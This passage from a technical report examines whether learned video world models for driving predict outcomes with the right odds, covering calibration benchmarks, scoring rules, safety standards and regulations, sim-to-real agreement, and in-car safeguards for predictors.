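Even for Orbis 2, the real outcome fell outside the samples more than twice as often as it should. In one example, which the team chose to show the failure, the car ahead slowed until it was 10.2 m away, but in all 16 of Epona's predicted futures it was between 20.7 and 31.9 m away. A planner that relied on those futures would assume the gap was at least twice its real size.

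The percentage outside the range depends on the number of samples, because a wider set of samples is easier to fall inside. The spread ratio does not have this problem:

ρ = E|X − X′| / E|X − Y|

X and X′ are two samples from the same history, and Y is the real value. For a correct model, two samples are on average as far from each other as a sample is from the real value, so ρ is 1. All eleven models had a ρ below 1. If Orbis 2's samples followed a bell curve centred in the right place, its ρ of 0.76 would mean that they had about 64% of the real spread. Liu and colleagues added this measure after they had the results, so it describes the error but was not part of the preregistered test.

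Samples can also be shifted away from what really happened. Epona and DrivingWorld generally put the car ahead too far away, which could lead a planner to brake late, while Wan2.1-VACE, Vista and VaViM put it too close. The largest shifts were in the ego vehicle's motion. Cosmos3-Nano, Epona and LTX-2.5 moved it too far, and Vista, Cosmos3-Edge, DriveLaW-Video and DrivingWorld didn't move it far enough. For five models, the real distance travelled at junctions fell outside the range of all 16 samples in at least 70% of cases. In those five, the shift reached its full size within 0.8 seconds, so they seem to start at the wrong speed.

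Vista's speed error is understandable because it received only the last frame, which does not show speed. Epona also got the speed wrong, even though it received the car's past positions. A planner or simulator would normally supply the car's future path as well, which might remove some of this error. No model in DriveOddsBench received future actions, so the benchmark cannot measure how much.

Neither model type nor size explains the ranking. Driving models came first and in the last three places. Orbis 2, with 1 billion parameters, did better than the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos3-Nano and the 22-billion-parameter LTX-2.5. ReWorld-Video and DriveLaW-Video each have 2 billion parameters and use the same last second of video, but one came third and the other last. The top three are too close to separate statistically. VaViM's figure covers only two of the five situations because the software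 could not measure the others reliably in its video. The models also differ in training data and in how much history they use, so a larger version of any of them might still be better calibrated.

### A forecast that ignores the scene

A forecast can pass the rank test without using the video. Suppose half of the histories show a queue, where the gap after four seconds is about 10 m, and half show an open road, where it is about 50 m. A predictor that ignores the video and draws gaps at random from past recordings will predict about 10 m or about 50 m with equal odds every time. The real gap then ranks in the lower half of the samples in queues and in the upper half on open roads, so the ranks are uniform when all the histories are pooled.

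The proof above applies to any mix of scenes, because the real outcome and the random draws come from the same overall distribution across the whole collection. Weather forecasters call a forecast drawn from this overall distribution climatology. It gives the right overall frequency of each outcome but cannot help a planner decide what to do on a particular street.

A proper score detects the problem. A score is proper if a forecaster can do no better on average than to give the true distribution for each scene. Liu and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), on which lower is better:

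CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|

Here y is the real value. In a queue, samples from the forecast that ignores the scene are on average 20 m from the real gap and 20 m from one another, so the forecast scores 20 − 20/2 = 10 m. A forecast that predicts 10 m in queues and 50 m on open roads scores about zero.

The last column of the table gives the percentage by which each model's score improves on climatology. In terms of three average quantities, it equals

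(I − D)/(U + I)

where U is the uncertainty that remains once one has seen the scene, I is the information the scene provides, and D is the model's distance from the true distribution. A model does better than climatology only if D is smaller than I. Vista and VaViM failed to do so, which means that gaps and distances drawn from other recordings would have been better forecasts than theirs.

Even a perfect model could score no higher than I/(U + I), and nobody knows that value for real traffic, so Orbis 2's 56% can't be used to judge how close the model is to perfect. The rank test has a known target but can fail to detect a forecast that ignores the scene, so it is best to use both measures.

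### Measurement error, controls and limits

The measuring software also makes mistakes. On real video, its median error for the gap to the car ahead was 1.3 m, and one reading in ten was off by 6 m or more. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that errors in measuring the real outcome can distort the plot of ranks. If such errors affected the recording but not the samples, the recorded value would fall outside the range of the samples too often, even if the model were correct.

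Liu and colleagues therefore used the same software on real and generated video. They also passed each recorded future through the model's autoencoder, so that both had the same compression artefacts. Errors that affect both equally cannot make a correct model fail, but they can make a poor model look better, because random errors spread out its samples.

As a control, the team treated one generated sample as the real outcome. The ranks were then close to uniform for every model, as they should be. The conclusions did not change when the team split the samples into two halves, used the unprocessed recordings, or treated lost cars as missing data.

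Passing the test would not prove that a model is calibrated. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when an evaluator pools the ranks, for example if a model puts cars too close in queues and too far away on open roads. The 2001 paper also notes that a U shape can come from samples that are too close together or from shifts that vary with conditions. The second happens in DriveLaW-Video, where the ego vehicle moves too little and oncoming cars stay in view too long. Liu and colleagues add that five quantities do not describe a whole video, and that their short histories all come from American cities.

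Hard braking was too rare to test for almost all of the models, which is the biggest gap for risk estimates. At a rate of 2%, the 65 histories with a moving car ahead would contain about one case. Sixteen samples are also too few to distinguish the rates in the opening example, because at either rate most sets of 16 would contain no hard braking. DriveOddsBench shows that the models get the odds of ordinary outcomes wrong. This makes their odds for rare outcomes hard to trust, but the benchmark does not measure how far off those odds are.

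### Scenes with known odds

In some scenes, anyone can calculate the odds, so an evaluator can test a single scene without pooling. Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *CaliBench*, gave six general video models nine such scenes, including a die, a roulette wheel and a ball falling through rows of pegs. Each model generated 32 videos per scene, and a vision-language model identified the outcomes. The error is the total variation distance:

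TV = ½ Σᵢ |p̂ᵢ − pᵢ|

Here p̂ᵢ is the fraction of videos in which outcome i occurred, and pᵢ is its true probability. The error is the share of probability placed on the wrong outcomes. In videos from Google's Veo 3.1, the die always landed on the same number, which gives an error of 0.83.

Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough readable videos, 28 were significantly miscalibrated. The other 16 may be as well, because a test with 32 videos can detect only large errors, such as 0.26 or more for a die. With the pegs, most models sent too many balls to the middle, much as the driving models kept their samples too close together. But in roulette, five of the six models landed on green too often. Cosmos3-Super landed on it in 6 of 12 readable videos, although the true chance is 1 in 37. A driving model could likewise predict some rare events too often and omit others.

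Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in *PAWBench*, with 50 videos for each of 50 scenes. Half of the scenes have known odds. For the other half, which includes a bottle flip, only the possible outcomes are known, so the benchmark counts how many of them appear. The average error in the scenes with known odds was 0.31. In 99% of simulations, a set of models that matched those odds had an average error below 0.09. Doubling the number of videos uncovered more of the possible outcomes for three of four models but barely made the frequencies more accurate.

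When Pu and colleagues tilted a pencil, which changes how it will fall, the models' predicted outcomes shifted too little or in the wrong direction. Adding irrelevant text to a picture of a peg board also shifted the predicted outcomes, even though it did not change the odds.

Cosmos 3 Super had the lowest error in PAWBench but the second-worst overall score in CaliBench. One reason is that CaliBench counts every unreadable video as an error, whereas PAWBench leaves out scenes with too many such videos. Neither benchmark includes traffic, so their rankings may not apply to driving.

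### Can developers correct the frequencies?

Liu and colleagues suggest making a model's samples more varied if they have too little spread, and correcting their mean, mostly for the car's speed, if they are shifted. They did not test either correction.

Reducing guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the model follows its prompt, can make the samples more varied. Sadeghi and colleagues tried this with Cosmos3-Super and the die. At the default setting of 6, the error was 0.31 and 97% of the videos were readable. At 1.5, the error fell to 0.17, about what a fair die would produce with so few rolls, but only 78% of the videos were readable. The test covered only one model and one scene, and five of the models in DriveOddsBench, including LTX-2.5 and Epona, already ran without guidance.

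Another way is to choose starting noises that differ more from one another than random ones do. Pu and colleagues found that this produced more of the possible outcomes with all three models they tried. It cut the frequency error from 0.30 to 0.20 for LTX-2.3, but by only about 0.01 for the other two models. Few of the LTX-2.3 scenes were readable, however. The method covers the model's existing distribution more evenly without changing it. The samples are no longer independent, so the 11.8% target does not apply to them.

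Correcting the mean has a precedent in weather forecasting. In *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024), the original rain forecasts were biased and too similar to one another, and statistical correction made them better calibrated. The corrected forecasts still had slightly too little spread at the heaviest rainfall amounts. Dirkson and Buehner warn that adjusting the spread to flatten a plot of ranks can make forecasts worse if the spread isn't the real fault. An engineer could correct a measured gap in driving video the same way, but the video would still show the car in the wrong place, and driving software under test would react to the video.

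Reweighting the samples is simple if the engineer knows the real frequency for that kind of situation and the generated braking resembles real braking. In the opening example, counting each generated case of hard braking four times brings the failure rate back to about 0.2%. The estimate is noisy, since 1,000 videos would contain only about five cases.

Developers can also change the mix of training data. *StressDream* (2026) found that Vista needed further training on relevant footage to generate plausible collisions. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, predictions started half a second before real collisions. Vista and GEM generated the collision in 9% and 12% of cases, and a model trained on accident videos did so in 86%. That model also generated collisions in 8% of similar-looking clips where none occurred. If one in 1,000 such situations ended in a crash, it would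 predict crashes about 80 times too often.

A planner can still benefit from such a model, because it only needs the more dangerous of two paths to get the worse score. In six trials with a pedestrian dummy crossing in front of a van, the accident-trained model selected braking at every decision point once the dummy had started to cross, while Vista did so at 30% of them. The accident-trained model also braked unnecessarily at 3 of 30 earlier points.

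An experiment by Pu and colleagues shows that changing the mix of training examples to correct one prediction can also change others. They trained five versions of a video model, each with a different proportion of pencils falling to the left. An upright pencil should fall left half of the time, and one leaning left should always fall left. More left-falling examples made both pencils fall left more often, and no version got both right. Training on accident videos may have a similar side effect. On the same clips, the accident-trained model generated false collisions in 8% of cases, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM.

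## What evidence would make a predictor fit for a safety-relevant job?

The evidence a predictor needs depends on its job, because a fault that does little harm in one job can be fatal in another. Suppose pedestrians tend to vanish from a predictor's video about two seconds into a rollout. If developers use prediction only as a training task, the driving network may learn slightly worse features. A perception system that forecasts only a fifth of a second ahead is unaffected. A planner may choose a path through the spot where the pedestrian will be, though it may be able to correct the path when the next real frame arrives. If the predictor is used as a test simulator, driving software that would have hit the pedestrian passes the test, and its developer may then install it in every car of a fleet.

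| Job | Worst failure | Who or what would notice | Measurement that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training task only | The network learns features that leave out a rare hazard | Engineers who test the finished driving software | Closed-loop driving results with and without the prediction task |
| Input to perception | A road user is missing or in the wrong place | The real frame, a fraction of a second later | Missed and misplaced road users at the delay the car actually has |
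| Judge of candidate plans | A dangerous path gets the best score | Other sensors or the safety driver, perhaps too late | How often paths rated safe lead to collisions on a track or in a trusted simulator |
| Test simulator | Unsafe software passes | Possibly nobody until a crash | Agreement with matched track and road tests, for each kind of failure |

A planner gets feedback only on the path it chose. If it rejects a safe path because the forecast wrongly shows a collision, no recording will reveal the mistake. A simulator gets no automatic feedback, so someone has to arrange matching real-world tests to compare it with.

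### What the standards and rules require

When a predictor leaves a pedestrian out of its forecast, usually nothing in it has broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards, where a system works as built but its specification or performance falls short. The 2022 edition is still current, though a replacement was at the working-draft stage in July 2026. Applying the standard means looking for the conditions that trigger the shortfall. These are harder to find for a learned predictor than for a radar with a known range, because nobody can tell from the network's weights which streets will cause errors.

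ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI inside series-production vehicles, so it applies to a predictor that runs in the car. It gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, and the development of AI outside the vehicle is beyond its scope, so it largely excludes a world model in a data centre. Developers may still use it as a reference where nothing more specific exists. ISO has already marked the document for revision. According to ISO's published contents list, the chapter on operation includes collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument and re-approving a system after retraining. Re-approval matters for predictors because training that corrects one forecast can spoil another, as Pu and colleagues found with falling pencils.

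UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600; third edition, 2023, still the latest in June 2026) covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application and environment. A usable claim about a predictor would be closer to "on dry city streets below 50 km/h, the forecast omits a visible pedestrian in fewer than one case in 10,000", backed by tests on those streets. Having the lowest FVD does not support a safety case.

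The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles cover simulators in the most detail. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how a manufacturer must show that its virtual tests are credible. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026 to add technical requirements for automated valet parking, but left the part on credibility unchanged.

| EU requirement | How a learned video simulator fits |
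|---|---|
| Store each version used for certification | Easy: keep the weights and settings |
| Make random models repeatable | Possible: keep the starting noise too, and make the hardware and driving software repeat exactly |
| Show that the validation data cover the intended use | Hard for rare hazards, which are a main reason to use such a simulator |
| Identify the parameters that most affect the results | Hard: the weights have no physical meaning, so testers can vary only the inputs |
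| Quantify uncertainty and add safety margins | Hard while sampled futures have the wrong spread, as DriveOddsBench found |
| Justify the tolerated gap between simulation and reality | Needs matched real tests |

The regulation lets a manufacturer validate the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately or all together. A network that generates everything at once can only be validated as a whole. Hybrid designs are easier to check. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes one in which OmniDreams generates only the sensor images, while a conventional simulator, AlpaSim, handles traffic and physics. Engineers can therefore test braking distances without the video network. The approval authority may also run its own physical tests.

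In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and manufacturers must combine simulation with track tests and trials on real roads. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation 171, which covers supervised driver assistance systems, also has an annex on the credibility of virtual tests.

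Under the new UN Regulation No. 185, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, assessors check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough situations to support the safety case. A million generated drives on easy streets would therefore add little. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence, but that is a stronger claim than the quoted paragraphs support.

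Regulators have not yet settled how good a simulator must be. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones left credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unresolved, and that a UN reference document on AI is due in June 2027. Euro NCAP (2025), which rates new cars for buyers, already has a procedure that would suit learned simulators. The manufacturer predicts the results for a grid of test cases, then Euro NCAP picks some at random and runs them physically. Because developers don't know which cases will be picked, they cannot tune the simulator to those alone.

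### Do results in a learned simulator match reality?

The direct test is to run the same policies (the programs that turn images into actions) from the same starting situations in both the learned simulator and a trusted setting, then compare the results. Most published comparisons that report numbers are for robot arms, and many use a conventional simulator as the trusted setting.

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of success rates, which is 1 if they lie on a rising straight line. A simulator that halved every success rate would still score 1. The correlation also doesn't show directly whether the policies come out in the right order, so *SimFoundry* (2026) adds the mean maximum rank violation:

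MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and j runs over the policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to i. If there are none, policy i contributes zero. Ranking a poor policy above a good one adds a much larger penalty than swapping two nearly equal ones.

*PrimeSim* (2026), *DriftWorld* (2026) and *BWM* (2026) each test a new world model against older ones.

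| World model | Trusted setting | Policies | Correlation | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeSim | LIBERO simulator | 8 | 0.99 | All correct |
| Wan2.2, fine-tuned | LIBERO simulator | 8 | 0.91 | Several errors |
| DriftWorld | Push-T simulator | 7 | 0.98 | One pair reversed |
| GPC | Push-T simulator | 7 | 0.86 | Several errors |
| BWM | RoboTwin simulator | 5 | 0.98 | – |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | RoboTwin simulator | 5 | 0.48 | – |

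In the first test, each policy started from the same 300 situations in both settings. PrimeSim's success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and never by more than 7. The fine-tuned Wan2.2 had a correlation of 0.91 but ranked the three best policies incorrectly. They succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of trials, while Wan2.2's estimates were 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which are 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points too low. Among these three alone, the mean maximum rank violation is 5 points. A developer who used Wan2.2 to decide which version to release would have picked the policy that succeeds in 82% of trials instead of the one that succeeds in 85%.

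The differences near the top of the table mean little because, with only five policies, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.98 runs from about 0.7 to almost 1. In the *BWM* comparison, a vision-language model judged whether each generated trial had succeeded, so some of the disagreement may come from its errors.

Comparisons with real robots are also encouraging, though simulators seem to predict the ranking of policies more easily than their success rates. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced a real-world leaderboard's ranking of eight policies using 100 hours of GPU time, and the agreement improved with more trials. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, though the simulated scores were slightly too high. It drew its 20 starting positions per task from the simulator's own training distribution,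 which makes agreement easier. In *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs the real scene instead of predicting video, the simulated scores were too low but the ranking was right.

These results are hard to transfer to cars. The policies in the *PrimeSim* test succeed in 29% to 85% of trials, so they are easy to tell apart. Two versions of a robotaxi's software might succeed in 99.98% and 99.99% of difficult encounters. The second version fails half as often, but an average error of 2.8 percentage points is 280 times the difference between the two success rates.

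Comparable figures for driving software are scarce, and Waymo publishes none. The planner that Liang and colleagues tested in generated worlds did far worse once its decisions moved the simulated car, but without matching real drives, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the planner and how much from the generated video.

### Why a policy learns to exploit its simulator

Suppose two policies approach a parked van. One slows down and hits an emerging pedestrian in 1 of 10,000 real approaches. The other keeps its speed and hits a pedestrian in 1 of 1,000. If pedestrians almost never emerge from behind vans in the simulator, both policies record almost no collisions, and the faster one scores better because it saves time. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where one policy is strictly better according to the model, but the other is strictly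 better in the real environment.

Random errors can cause trouble even when they favour no policy on average, because choosing the best score tends to select an option whose score was inflated by error. If a planner compares 256 paths that all pass equally far from other road users, and the forecast misjudges each clearance independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the path that looks best will appear to have about 1.4 m more room than it really has. This overestimate grows with the number of candidates, reaching about 1.9 m with 8,192, the larger of the two sets that Zhu and colleagues' planner compared.

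When a policy is trained in a simulator, each update makes the actions that raised its score more likely. If a flaw in the simulator raised the score, the policy will exploit that flaw more often in later trials. This may lead it into situations that were rare in the simulator's training data, where the forecasts are worst. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that the resulting actions can look optimal in the model and fail on the road.

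*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, as it is for any neural network that drives. The paper also derives a "safe horizon" within which a policy can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation. The proof concerns whether the model gets some comparison backwards, so it doesn't establish that the damage will be serious in a given car. It does show that a slightly better simulator wouldn't eliminate the problem.

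More varied training data should help. Recordings of good drivers contain few mistakes, and *SAFER* (2026) argues that a world model also needs examples of bad driving to learn the consequences of mistakes. Developers can't crash real cars to collect these examples, so *ReSim* (2025) adds data from a conventional simulator. The realism of the simulated crashes then limits how accurately the model can forecast dangerous driving.

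Developers should also test a policy in a different environment from the one it trained in, and reserve some track tests that they never use for tuning. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* notes that the agreement between simulated and real results depends on the policies tested, and that a simulator can misrank a controller that visits new states or exploits an artefact. A correlation of 0.99 on policies that trained elsewhere is therefore weak evidence about a policy that trained for a million trials in the simulator.

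### What a clean test record can prove

If a car fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in N trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on a predictor's failure rate is still about 1%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. For N trials, the limit is about 3/N with no failures and about 4.7/N with one.

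The same rule applies to distance. Each new Baidu model must complete 700,000 km of supervised driving without a dangerous situation, according to Gasgoo. If the risk is the same on every kilometre, meeting that requirement shows with 95% confidence that such situations occur less than once per 233,000 km. Showing a rate below one per 10 million km with the same confidence would take 30 million km without a dangerous situation, and strictly the count restarts whenever the software changes.

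Testing several versions weakens the evidence further. A version that has a dangerous situation every 233,000 km on average passes the test 5% of the time. If a developer tested 14 such versions, there would be an even chance that at least one passed.

Generated trials are cheap, so it's tempting to set N to a billion. But they bound the failure rate in the simulator. Call that rate Q and the real rate R, and let δ be the total variation distance between simulated and real test runs, the measure that CaliBench applied to dice. No event's probability can differ by more than δ between the two, so with N clean runs

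R ≤ Q + δ ≤ 3/N + δ

With a million clean runs and δ = 0.001, the limit is 0.001003. Nearly all of it comes from δ, so a thousand times as many runs would hardly lower it. Showing that δ is small requires real driving. If the simulator never produces a certain hazard, it takes 3,000 real runs without that hazard to show that it occurs in fewer than 1 run in 1,000.

Generated runs are often not independent of each other either. With k rollouts from each starting scene and a correlation of c between outcomes that share a start, N runs carry about as much information as

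N / (1 + (k − 1)·c)

independent ones. A hundred rollouts from each of 1,000 scenes make 100,000 runs, but at c = 0.2 they are worth about 4,800.

A better use of a simulator is to estimate only what can't be measured on the road. Suppose road recordings show that another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 km, and the software fails in 1 of 1,000 simulated cut-ins. The estimate is then one failure per 10 million km, which is far too rare for the developer to measure directly. This estimate still depends on the simulated drivers behaving realistically. If real drivers brake less helpfully and the software actually fails in 1 of 100 cut-ins, failures are ten times as frequent. A developer could feasibly test 300 cut-ins on a track, and if the software handled them all, that would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with about 95% confidence.

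### Safeguards while driving

A car can store each forecast and compare it with the frame that arrives at the predicted moment. Comparing road users is more useful than comparing pixels, for the reasons given earlier, so the car should check whether the forecast included each pedestrian in the new frame and how far off the predicted position was. If the errors grow, the car can stop using the predictor.

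The alarm threshold needs to be set carefully because, at 10 frames a second, a check that wrongly goes off on 1 in 1,000 frames produces 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring several bad frames in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if errors were independent, because one patch of glare can spoil many successive forecasts.

This check also comes late, because a four-second forecast can be verified only after four seconds, when a car at 50 km/h has travelled 56 m. Accuracy a tenth of a second ahead is weak evidence of accuracy four seconds ahead. Forecasts for the rejected paths can never be compared with real frames, because the car doesn't take those paths. A second check can run before the planner acts. In the forecast, every pedestrian the tracker lists should stay visible, leave the view, or pass behind something. If a listed pedestrian vanishes in any other way, the forecast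 is wrong and the car can discard it at once.

The car should also ignore forecasts beyond the horizon at which developers have tested the predictor. This limits its speed. Let H be the tested horizon, D the time from the last camera frame to the finished forecast, and a the braking deceleration. When the forecast is ready, it covers another H − D seconds. Stopping from speed v takes v/a seconds, so the forecast covers a complete stop only if

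v ≤ a·(H − D)

For a horizon of 3 seconds, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the limit is 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the limit falls to 36 km/h. The delay D should be the longest the system permits, not the average, and the car should discard any forecast that arrives later. Zeng and Dong propose reporting how much computation a planner uses alongside its closed-loop results, which would make slow forecasts easier to spot in published work.

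Finally, the car needs a fallback that doesn't use the forecast, such as a rule that brakes when measured distances and speeds indicate a collision. If the predictor and the fallback each miss 1 hazard in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, they both miss about 1 hazard in a million. But if a tenth of the predictor's misses come from darkness that also makes the fallback fail, they both miss about 1 in 10,000. A fallback based on radar or lidar is therefore more useful than a second program that reads the same camera.

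The safest arrangement lets a forecast make the car more cautious than the fallback requires, but never less cautious. If the forecast misses a pedestrian, the car is then no worse off than it would be without a predictor. False alarms still need a limit, because braking for a pedestrian who isn't there is annoying and can cause a rear-end collision. The arrangement also gives up some of the predictor's benefit, since the car can't use a forecast to move into a gap that is too small by the fallback's standard.

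### Should developers rely on predicted video now?

The case for using a predictor to test driving software is strongest where the predictor's mistakes do little harm. When a generated drive shows the software hitting a cyclist, engineers can recreate the situation on a track. If the failure doesn't occur there, they have lost some time, and if it does, they have found a real fault without endangering a cyclist. For this use, the predictor doesn't have to estimate the probability of the crash correctly or reproduce physics perfectly. The alternatives are also weak, because recorded traffic can't react to the software and engineers can't arrange for a child to run into the road during a road test. The robot studies suggest that a good world model can also separate clearly better versions of the software from clearly worse ones, which is enough to decide what to test physically first.

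A simulated test that finds no failures deserves much less trust than one that finds a failure. The software may be safe, or the simulator may have left out a pedestrian, stopped the car faster than its tyres allow, or made other drivers yield too readily. Current models have all of these faults to some degree, and a policy trained in the simulator will tend to exploit them. So predicted video is useful now for finding failures, but it shouldn't replace road or track evidence when a company decides whether to release software.

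Developers can use prediction solely as a training task for in-car software without special approval, provided that they test the finished software as thoroughly as any other. For perception, shifting the labels along the measured motion did almost as well as a learned forecaster over 0.18 seconds in Luc and colleagues' test and is far easier to verify. A learned forecaster therefore needs to show enough benefit to justify the harder verification. A predictor used to evaluate candidate plans should have an independent fallback.

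A carmaker with a learned simulator and a test track could run the missing experiment. The carmaker would take perhaps 20 versions of its driving software, including several trained in the simulator and several with deliberate faults, and publish the simulator's predicted failure rate for each version in each track scenario. An outside body would then randomly choose which combinations to run with real cars and dummies. If the faulty versions failed on the track as often as predicted, and the simulator-trained ones failed no more often than predicted, that would be a reason to let simulated results replace some of the physical tests.
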